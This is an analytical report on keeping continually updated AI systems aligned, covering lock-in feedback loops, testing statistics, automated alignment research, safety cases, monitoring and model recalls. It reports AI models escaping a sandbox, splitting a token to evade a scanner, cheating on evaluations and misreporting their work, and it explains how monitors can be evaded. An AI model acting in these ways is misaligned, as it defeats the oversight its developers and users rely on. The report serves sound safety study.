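Bob's case involves one person. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how an AI and a whole population influence each other. In its mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number, each taking repeated noisy measurements. In every round, the people also tell the AI their beliefs, the AI combines these and broadcasts the result, and each person combines the broadcast with their own evidence.

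The people's mistake is to treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it contains what they told the AI earlier. They count their own opinions twice and then report the inflated result back to the AI. Let *λ*₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and *λ*₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A round trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the old opinions by

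(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂.

If this number is below 1, the echo fades and everyone approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new evidence accumulates only steadily, so errors from the first few rounds outweigh the evidence and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, the number exceeds 1 if each side gives the other a weight just above 0.1.

"Wrong" here means any answer except the exact truth, so the theorem doesn't show that the error will be large. The weights may also shrink as the group grows, because people tend to give less weight to each person in a larger group. Fact-checking, and abilities that an AI gains from sources other than people, would also counteract the error. Frequent updates are still a risk in the theorem's model. If a builder retrains an AI every few hours on users' reactions, the feedback loop runs faster, and users are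 unlikely to discount what the AI tells them on the grounds that it came from them.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that summarised those opinions back to them. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for the young, opinions moved towards one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In one run they started out split, averaging near the middle, and after 200 rounds they had gathered around 0.9. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the simulation shows that the loop can work in language but doesn't show how strongly it affects real people.

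For evidence about real people, they used WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured diversity by how widely the concepts were spread across it. For their main tests they kept only concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If newer models feed people's own ideas back to them, the trend in diversity should turn downwards when a new version arrives.

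By their main measure, it did so at all three version changes they could test, although the result for one depended on the measure. Over the whole year, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for other influences, all six measures pointed to a fall after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

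Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. A new version may simply attract different tasks. The data also record what people typed, which isn't the same as what they believe. Experiments that randomly assign people to different versions would give much better evidence, and the companies that operate chatbots are best placed to run them.

### Values that people can revise

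A builder has to act before any theory settles these questions, but it can publish the values it is aiming for so that people can see when those values change. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are examples, and both companies have revised them. A useful document would also have dated versions, give the reason for each change, and separate a few commitments that should be very hard to alter, such as not helping to make weapons of mass destruction, from the rest.

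When the document changes, the builder still has to train the new values into the system and test for them. The system can also drift while the document stays the same. An update check therefore has to compare each version of the system with the current document as well as with the previous version.

Public input can help decide what goes into the document. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and trained a model on the result. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that such exercises should be clearer about what they collect. It rejects Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to use and instead defines them as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". By this definition, "order me a burger" expresses a preference, "never order me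 fast food" is a rule, and looking after one's health may be a value. The value is the most useful of the three when circumstances change, because a later reviser can see from it what the rule was for.

A company that asks only its users for input may collect opinions that its own product has influenced. Suppose 70% of users want an assistant to stop correcting their mistakes, compared with 40% of similar people whom the company has randomly kept on a waiting list. The 30-point difference is the product's effect on opinion. This doesn't make the users wrong, since they may have learned something the others don't know, but reviewers shouldn't treat the 70% as an independent reason for the change.

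Reviews should also happen on a fixed schedule, not only when enough people complain, because users who have adapted to a bad system won't complain about it. Keeping the document stable between reviews lets testers measure the system against it. If the values could change with every version of a frequently updated product, nobody could tell deliberate changes from drift. Very frequent reviews would bring back some of that problem, and very rare ones would entrench old mistakes.

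### Who should approve a revision?

The company's advantages are that it knows the system best, can act fastest, and has to make any revision work in practice. But it earns more when its users are easier to satisfy, and its product can make them easier to satisfy. If it also approves revisions, it influences public opinion, decides what that opinion means for the document, and judges its own system by the result. Carroll and colleagues find that even a builder that cares only about users' welfare would have difficulty avoiding bad influence, and they expect commercial pressure to make this harder.

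On fairness, *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that people need to choose the principles together so that some don't simply impose their views on others. Yudkowsky, who disagrees with much else in this approach, also thinks an AI's programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. The system itself shouldn't be the one to approve changes to its values because, as Omohundro argued, it would judge them by its present ones.

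These are good reasons to give final approval to a body outside the company, whose members the company can't appoint or dismiss. It would need the legal power to refuse a revision, and access to the test results and the comparisons between users and non-users. The main worry is that it could impose its own views instead, especially if a government controlled it. Publishing its reasons and limiting its members' terms would reduce this risk but not remove it. People in different countries also disagree about values, so if the product is sold in many countries, a single body might have to set only a short list of common principles and leave the rest to local bodies.

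An outside body couldn't review a new version every five hours, but it could approve changes to the document and leave the company to test each version against the document. The company could tighten a restriction immediately when it found a danger, and would need approval only to loosen one. Tightening can also do harm, as Composer's excess of clarifying questions showed on a small scale, so an emergency restriction should lapse after a set time unless the outside body confirms it.

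## How can a builder keep a changing system aligned?

A builder can keep a self-changing system close to its intended values by treating every change as unsafe until it passes a series of checks that the system can't alter. The builder needs several checks because each one misses some kinds of failure. Together they work fairly well on common, well-understood faults, but much less well on rare faults and on behaviour that appears only in situations nobody tested.

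### One change, from suggestion to use

Suppose an office assistant pays a company's invoices and checks before each payment whether a manager has approved the supplier. To save time, it suggests changing its own tools so that it keeps a list of approved suppliers instead of checking each time.

The builder first runs the changed assistant in a sandbox, an isolated test environment with invented invoices and no access to a bank. This catches changes that make the assistant crash, delete files or try to access systems it doesn't need. It misses problems that arise only with real customers, and an assistant can sometimes get out of the sandbox. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which an internal model was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on called for results on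 GitHub, a site for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub.

Capability tests then check that the assistant still pays the right amounts to the right accounts. If they include problems the old version could solve, they catch serious damage, such as the edit that cut a small Qwen model's accuracy to zero. They tend to miss small losses. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reject a training method if the new model's 95% confidence interval on any of three general benchmarks falls entirely below the original model's. A real loss of a point or two can pass that rule because it is hard to distinguish from noise. Such losses can add up unnoticed if the builder compares each version only with the one before. At half a point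 per change, forty changes could lower the score by 20 points without failing any test. Also comparing each version with one fixed reference version would reveal the decline.

In the safety tests, the assistant receives invoices it should refuse, such as one from an unapproved supplier or one with a forged message about a new bank account. The system must not be able to edit these tests, the program that marks them or the record of results. It also shouldn't be able to swap its code after passing. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, approval covers only the exact code that a monitor has read, so any edit cancels it, and the evaluator does not score unapproved code.

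Safety tests catch known faults, including old ones that return. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press ahead with a task without asking permission. But safety tests miss faults that appear only in situations they leave out. The invoice assistant passes every test because none includes a manager who withdraws an approval.

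A person who reads the proposal might think of that. Stored permissions also made GPT-5.6 Sol's programs unsafe in the study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. A human reviewer, ideally one who gains nothing from the change, can therefore catch a mistake in the idea itself. Human review fails for changes that people can't interpret, such as a new value in 48 layers of a network, and when reviewers have too much to read. To make review easier, Chen and colleagues require their AI agents to write a short paper on each method before they see any result. A monitor, which is itself a language model, rejects the method if the code does something materially different from what the paper describes.

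If the reviewer approves the list, the builder gives the new version to its own staff or a few customers to catch failures that appear only in real conditions. While OpenAI's staff were trying out its long-running model, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the model, so it split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them while its program ran. OpenAI had no test for such behaviour. It suspended access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and then restored limited access.

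A limited trial misses rare and slow failures. If each customer withdraws approval from one supplier a year on average, a two-week trial with twenty customers has only a slightly better than even chance of including a withdrawal. Even then, the assistant would go wrong only if that supplier also sent an invoice during the trial.

Monitoring continues after full release and catches known kinds of trouble while people can still limit the damage. It misses harm that builds up from steps that each look acceptable, unless the monitor tracks the whole sequence. OpenAI's new monitor tracks the sequence and can pause a session. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on a machine.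 The command did no harm only because it timed out, so OpenAI's severity rating seems too low.

Alerts also need a quick response. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects staff to pause the affected activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An invoice assistant could make hundreds of payments in that time.

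A rollback restores the old tool if the builder kept it and the assistant doesn't control the rollback, but it can't recover lost money or withdraw information that other people have seen. For example, OpenAI quickly closed its model's post on GitHub, but others had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one produced by Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

A faulty model may also have written training data or graded other models' answers. If a builder discards the model but keeps using the data it wrote, the fault may return. OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September 2026, therefore call for a process that can identify every time the model was used in either way, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, 2026).

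### How much a clean test shows

Suppose a version breaks a rule with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a violation is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n*. A builder who wants to rule out a violation rate above 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 clean trials, and another 3,000 after every change. If one violation turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

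The table shows what a test of 3,000 trials would do with versions of different quality.

| True violation rate | Chance that one version passes | Chance that at least one of 100 such versions passes | Violations per day at 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 0.004% | 0.4% | 333 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 99.4% | 100 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% | Almost 100% | 33 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | Almost 100% | 10 |

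The second row is the most worrying for a system that changes often. A version with a violation rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 usually fails, but if the system proposes 100 such versions, at least one will almost certainly pass. Cursor's five-hour cycle would produce 100 versions in about three weeks. Most changes will probably have a lower violation rate, but even if only ten of the 100 versions have this one, the chance that at least one of them passes is about 40%.

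Longer tests solve this part of the problem fairly easily. With about 7,600 clean trials per change instead of 3,000, the chance that any of 100 such versions passes drops to 5%. Rare faults need much more testing, since ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, notes that a problem can be too rare to show up in tests but still common enough to occur in use.

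The calculation also assumes that nobody has used the test cases to choose the change. Suppose a builder tests every version on the same 3,000 cases, and none of them triggers a certain fault. A version with that fault will pass every time, and a loop that keeps whatever passes will accumulate such versions. Testing on 3,000 fresh cases would have a 95% chance of exposing a fault that occurs in 1 in 1,000 cases.

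Repeating a noisy test until a version passes is no better. A version with a 1-in-1,000 fault has a 64% chance of passing at least once in twenty attempts on fresh cases. Some agents in Chen and colleagues' study did something similar by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

A test can become unreliable even if the system never sees the answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let AI agents send unlimited predictions to a remote scoring service. The agents worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

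Chen and colleagues deal with this by using three sets of tests. The agents try to raise their scores on the first set. For the strictest checks, the researchers use a second set, which the agents never see, to choose among the leading methods. They then test the chosen method with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and do not use the result to select anything. A builder that uses the result of a final test to choose between versions needs a new final test.

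Even fresh test cases come only from the situations that the builder thought to include. If 1% of real use falls outside them, the system could commit a violation in every one of those cases and still have a perfect test record. The overall rate would then be 1 in 100, ten times the rate that 3,000 clean trials seemed to rule out. More trials of the same kind wouldn't detect these violations.

### Frozen, bounded and open-ended designs

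A builder can reduce the amount of testing by limiting what is able to change.

| Design | What can change after sale | What the tests cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at sale | Nothing, until the builder releases a new version | The version in use | It falls behind when people's values or circumstances change |
| Change within fixed bounds | Named parts, within limits that the system can't edit | The limits, and some or all of the versions they allow | Something harmful may still lie within the limits |
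| Open-ended change | Any part, perhaps including the procedure for making changes | Only the version tested | The next change can undo what the test showed |

A product is frozen only if its memory, instructions and tools are fixed as well as its weights. Shao and colleagues found that a coding agent's own notes weakened its refusals even though its weights hadn't changed.

Limiting how a system can change lets a builder test versions that don't exist yet. If a system can only turn ten settings on or off, it has 1,024 possible versions, and testing each one 3,000 times takes about three million trials. That is feasible if the trials are cheap and automatic. Nobody can test every note that a system might write to itself, so for memory and instructions the limits have to apply to the system's actions instead. For example, the payment software could check each supplier's approval itself instead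 of relying on the assistant's list. The assistant could then rewrite its notes freely without being able to pay an unapproved supplier, although it could still pay late or send rude emails.

The Darwin Gödel Machine was bounded in one important way, because its agents couldn't edit the rules for choosing versions. Cursor's Composer is closer to the open-ended design, since each update can change all its weights. Training a successor is open-ended by nature, because the laboratory wants abilities that the old model lacked.

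For most products that learn after sale, letting the system change only within set limits looks like the best choice. The permission programs of Zhang, Wang and colleagues became much cheaper to run without becoming unsafe, so strict limits needn't remove most of the benefit, at least where software can check the result.

### Using AI to align AI

Laboratories can't bound a successor so tightly, and their staff are already short of time for checking. Several researchers have therefore tried to hand part of the alignment work to AI. The best-known attempt is an Anthropic experiment described in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which a weak model stood in for people and a strong one for future systems cleverer than people. AI agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two people recovered 23%. The methods transferred unevenly. The best one, which nine copies of Claude Opus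 4.6 had developed on chat data, closed 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on code. Another closed 75% on maths but made the model worse on code. When the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which is within the noise.

Anthropic's summary describes the method tried in production as the agents' most effective. According to the technical report by Wen and colleagues, that method had closed 78% of the gap. It estimates where the weak teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects the teacher's labels before training. So the production trial was disappointing for one good method, and the method behind the 97% figure may not have been tried in production.

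The agents also found ways around the problem. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and they conclude that designing good tests is replacing coming up with ideas as the main bottleneck in this kind of research.

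In August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave their agents the more practical job of repairing ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Their report was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title describes the results better because it drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received a score. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed. The agents' target was the geometric mean of three to five such scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on only some of the benchmarks.

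The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved on the original model in a test the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% with 20% for human researchers. This comparison heavily favours the agents, because the 20% is the average for proposals from six people who couldn't revise them, while the 85% is an average of the best results from several runs, one of which included more than 150 attempts. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%.

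A smaller trial is more relevant to a chain of successors. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is a first hint that a weaker model can remove many known faults from a stronger one, as the hopeful argument that each generation can align the next requires. The trial covered only one generation and only faults that already have benchmarks. Anthropic also didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a system that keeps changing would go through.

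### When the overseer shares the fault

In the main August study, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and searched the records for cheating. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 records (2.4%), which the researchers excluded. Agents had resubmitted old methods, built training data to imitate a benchmark and concealed steps that broke the rules. The 2.4% includes only the cheating Claude detected, and a model may well miss the same problems in another copy's work as in its own.

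*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) turns this into a general objection. AI researchers that share weights, data and training will tend to make the same mistakes. Reviewers remove the mistakes they recognise, so those that remain are the ones people are least likely to catch. The forum version adds that a safety assessment can fail because it treats related results as independent, even if no single piece of evidence is wrong.

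Suppose three overseers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss about one fault in a thousand. But if half of each overseer's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three miss about 5% of faults, or fifty times as many. Adding more copies of the same overseer barely reduces that 5%.

Chen and colleagues reply that their kind of task is comparatively safe to automate, because they test each repair against benchmarks chosen in advance and don't have to rely on an overseer's open-ended judgement. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using automated researchers to test and improve the evaluation methods themselves. For example, people could plant known faults in a model and record which overseers, including some from different companies, find them. This would measure how often the overseers miss the same faults.

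The reply convincingly answers the objection for faults that someone can plant or measure, but not for faults that nobody has thought of. Human researchers also share biases, as the objectors accept, so returning to purely human review would reduce the problem but not remove it.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A builder can try to combine test scores, reviews and monitoring records into a single argument, called a safety case, because this evidence alone doesn't settle whether to go ahead. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that the idea comes from safety-critical industries. In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic says a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. Ideally, it would instead give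 an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, supported by an argument that others can check.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Developers would have to argue that a model is safe earlier than release, which makes sense for models that can do harm during training. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

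In the documents, developers would have to show that training doesn't reward cheating, that the model can't get out of its sandbox, and that monitors would notice misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a review in which an employee who didn't write the case looks for flaws in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior staff, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new security hole undermines the case, the company has to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

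*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that asking people to build an argument for safety invites motivated reasoning, and the dissenting report is a sensible answer to that. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for the company that wants the model. The proposal also covers only reinforcement learning, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that it leaves out deployment inside and outside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider process that requires one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it is released to the public.

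Some outside scrutiny began the same month. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo has a team of six at the company for four months to assess four claims about models that might secretly work against their developers:

1. Training did not encourage such behaviour.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
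3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, from its reports, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give outsiders the same access as employees.

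### The limits of reading a model's reasoning

Apollo's fourth claim may be the hardest to keep true as models improve. Leading models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, which gives monitors a chance to see a plan in advance. The model that split the access token wrote in its reasoning, and told the user, that it was doing so to get past the scanner. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating in the August study because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

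A model can also misbehave without writing down why. If training penalises any mention of cheating in the reasoning, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines therefore say automatic graders shouldn't see the reasoning at all. Reasoning can also look harmless when the fault lies in a tool, and the monitor that Das and colleagues tested did worst on these faults.

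Complete and honest reasoning is of little use if people can't follow it. People could still understand the agents' ideas in the weak-to-strong experiment, but Wen and colleagues expect agents to produce ideas that are hard to verify if training rewards only results. They suggest also training the agents to be easy to understand. It would probably be safer to apply that training only to the agents' finished reports, because rewarding clear reasoning could teach a model to write its reasoning to get a good grade.

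Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has added classifiers that check a model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The whole system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. The classifiers can detect signs of misbehaviour that don't appear in the model's text, but they too have to be trained on examples, so they may miss an unfamiliar kind.

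OpenAI has found that its models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company proposes that developers agree on a series of capability limits, and that the conditions for passing the first limit focus on whether people can still monitor the model. It leaves open who would enforce the limits.

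## What control does a builder lose once the system is released?

Update checks, monitoring and rollback work only while the builder can reach the system. A builder that runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it can still do all three, and can withdraw the model within hours, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the product learns on customers' machines, the builder can do only as much as those customers allow. Once the builder publishes the weights, it has no control over the copies. Keeping a system in the laboratory doesn't guarantee control either. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were still testing got into other organisations' computers.

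### Five forms of release

| Form of release | Can the builder see later changes? | Can it stop the system? | Can it repair every copy? | Can it roll back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Yes, if staff monitor it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted, for vetted customers | Yes, as far as contracts allow | Yes, for one customer or all | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted, for everyone | Yes, but mostly through automatic monitors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
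| Learning on the customer's machines | Only if the copy reports back | Only if the copy needs the builder's servers to run | Only where the owner installs the repair | Only with the owner's help |
| Open weights | No | No | No | No, though users can return to the original file |

A builder can also limit internal use of a model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models by the end of November 2026, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company has also postponed giving all its staff access to one.

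With hosted access, the model stays on the builder's computers and customers send it requests. The builder could in principle read everything, but many customers want it to delete their data quickly. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, and it acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that this policy has real drawbacks with customers. A builder that vets its customers can also give some of them abilities it withholds from the public.

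A builder that hosts its model still can't take back the answers it has given customers. A rival can train another model on those answers, a practice called distillation. OpenAI strengthened its protections against this for GPT-6.2, according to the passages of its system card that Mowshowitz quotes.

A product that learns on customers' machines is harder to repair. Nous Research can publish a fix for Hermes Agent, but whoever runs the agent decides whether to install it. Suppose 10,000 customers have a faulty version, and each month half of those who still have it install the fix. After six months, about 156 still have the fault. The builder could make the software contact its servers before it runs, but customers often choose local software to avoid that dependence, and a skilled customer could remove the check. Some local agents rely on a hosted model, whose builder can cut them off, but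 their notes and tools stay on the customer's machine and can be used with another model.

With open weights, the builder doesn't know how many copies exist. Fan and colleagues had a downloaded copy of Qwen3.5 edit itself, and its maker, Alibaba, would have no way of detecting such edits by others. Publishing a corrected model doesn't remove the old one from anyone's computer. Open weights also have advantages for users, because outsiders can study the model, nobody can withdraw it, and anyone who dislikes a change can go back to the original file.

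A builder can always move from a narrow release to a wider one, but it can only go back if customers don't yet have copies. This is a good reason to start narrow when the system's behaviour is uncertain. (Whether withholding a model concentrates too much power in the builder is a separate question.)

### When every copy changes separately

If 10,000 customers each have a copy that changes once a day, the copies go through 3.65 million versions in a year. Ruling out a violation rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean trials per version, or 11 billion in all. Cursor's Composer changes more often, every five hours, but all its customers get the same new weights. That makes only about 1,750 versions a year, and automatic tests can cover every one.

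An audit of one copy helps in judging the others only to the extent that they change in the same way. Suppose each day's change randomly moves some unmeasured trait, such as readiness to share personal data, up or down by about one unit, independently in each copy. After a year, a copy is typically about 19 units from where it started, but the most extreme of the 10,000 copies is probably more than 70 units away. An auditor who examined one ordinary copy would learn almost nothing about the most extreme one.

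If something also pushes every copy in the same direction by a tenth of a unit per day, the average moves by about 36 units in a year, which the builder could easily detect by testing a few dozen copies. Sampling therefore works well for finding drift that the copies share, which might come from the builder's own reward or instructions, but it is likely to miss the occasional copy that one customer has corrupted.

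An auditor might test 300 of 10,000 copies at random and find no serious fault. If the test never misses a fault, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the copies have one. But that could still mean nearly 100 faulty copies, and if only one copy is faulty, the sample has a 3% chance of including it. The copies will also have changed again by the next day.

Agents can diverge even when the builder hosts them. Anthropic's "dreaming", for instance, gives different customers' agents different memories, even though they all share the same weights. But a builder that hosts the agents can still search their memories for a known problem, where customers permit it, and can switch off the feature for everyone.

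Divergence also makes repairs less reliable. A fix designed for the original may not work on a copy that has rewritten the part the fix changes. Restoring the original version works, but deletes everything the customer has taught the system, so many customers will resist it. A builder could reduce this problem by keeping the limits on the system's actions in a fixed core and storing what the system learns separately. The builder could then replace the core without deleting what the system has learned, at least where the customer hasn't altered the core.

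### Tay

The best-known case of users corrupting a product is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft meant it to learn from its conversations. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a senior research executive at Microsoft, apologised and said that some users had coordinated an attack exploiting a weakness the company had overlooked. Microsoft had tested Tay with several groups beforehand, and about 40 million people in China were already using its earlier chatbot, XiaoIce.

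Tay is weaker evidence about learning than people often assume. Some of its worst posts repeated words that users had told it to repeat, which required no lasting change in the system. Lee's account doesn't separate these from posts that reflected something Tay had learned.

Microsoft ran Tay itself, through one public account, so it could silence the bot and delete its posts, although other people had already saved many of them. A week later, the company accidentally put Tay back online during testing and had to take it down again. If Microsoft had instead sold 10,000 copies that learned on customers' own machines, each would have picked up different habits, and the company would have heard only about the habits that somebody reported.

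### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The order was an export control, and Goldstein names the Commerce Department as its source in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

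According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic argued that this was far too little to justify a recall. When it repeated the tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It also warned that recalling models for such narrow faults would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and supplied most of the public technical detail, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the government overreacted. The company reports that researchers at a US government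 testing centre examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

To restore access to the models, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the user gets an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

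The repair involved security commitments as well as technical work. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to these commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's list includes giving the government early access to new models and their safeguards, telling it quickly about serious ways round those safeguards, and providing staff and computing for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the process as working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

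Anthropic could stop the model everywhere within hours and repair it once for all customers because it had never handed over the weights. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities. Its maker, Moonshot AI, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and no order could recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The suspension also cut off users whom the order didn't cover, because Anthropic had no way to separate them from those it did. Anthropic described the product as serving hundreds of millions of people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A business that depends on a hosted model also needs a fallback, since the model may become unavailable without notice even when the business has done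 nothing wrong and the builder wants to keep the model running.

### Restricting and withholding Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows what a builder can do with finer controls. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra reached the Critical threshold. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

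OpenAI then released the same model with different limits for different users. It gave the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. The general version went first to selected organisations and, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

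The general version relies on several layers of protection. In tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI adds classifiers and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Other monitors check for unauthorised actions by the model and can halt a task midway. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues. For developers who connect through their own software, the task stops. OpenAI expects these checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

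If Astra's weights were published, its builder could no longer enforce any of these safeguards. Anyone who ran the model themselves could leave out the classifiers and monitors, and could weaken its refusals with further training.

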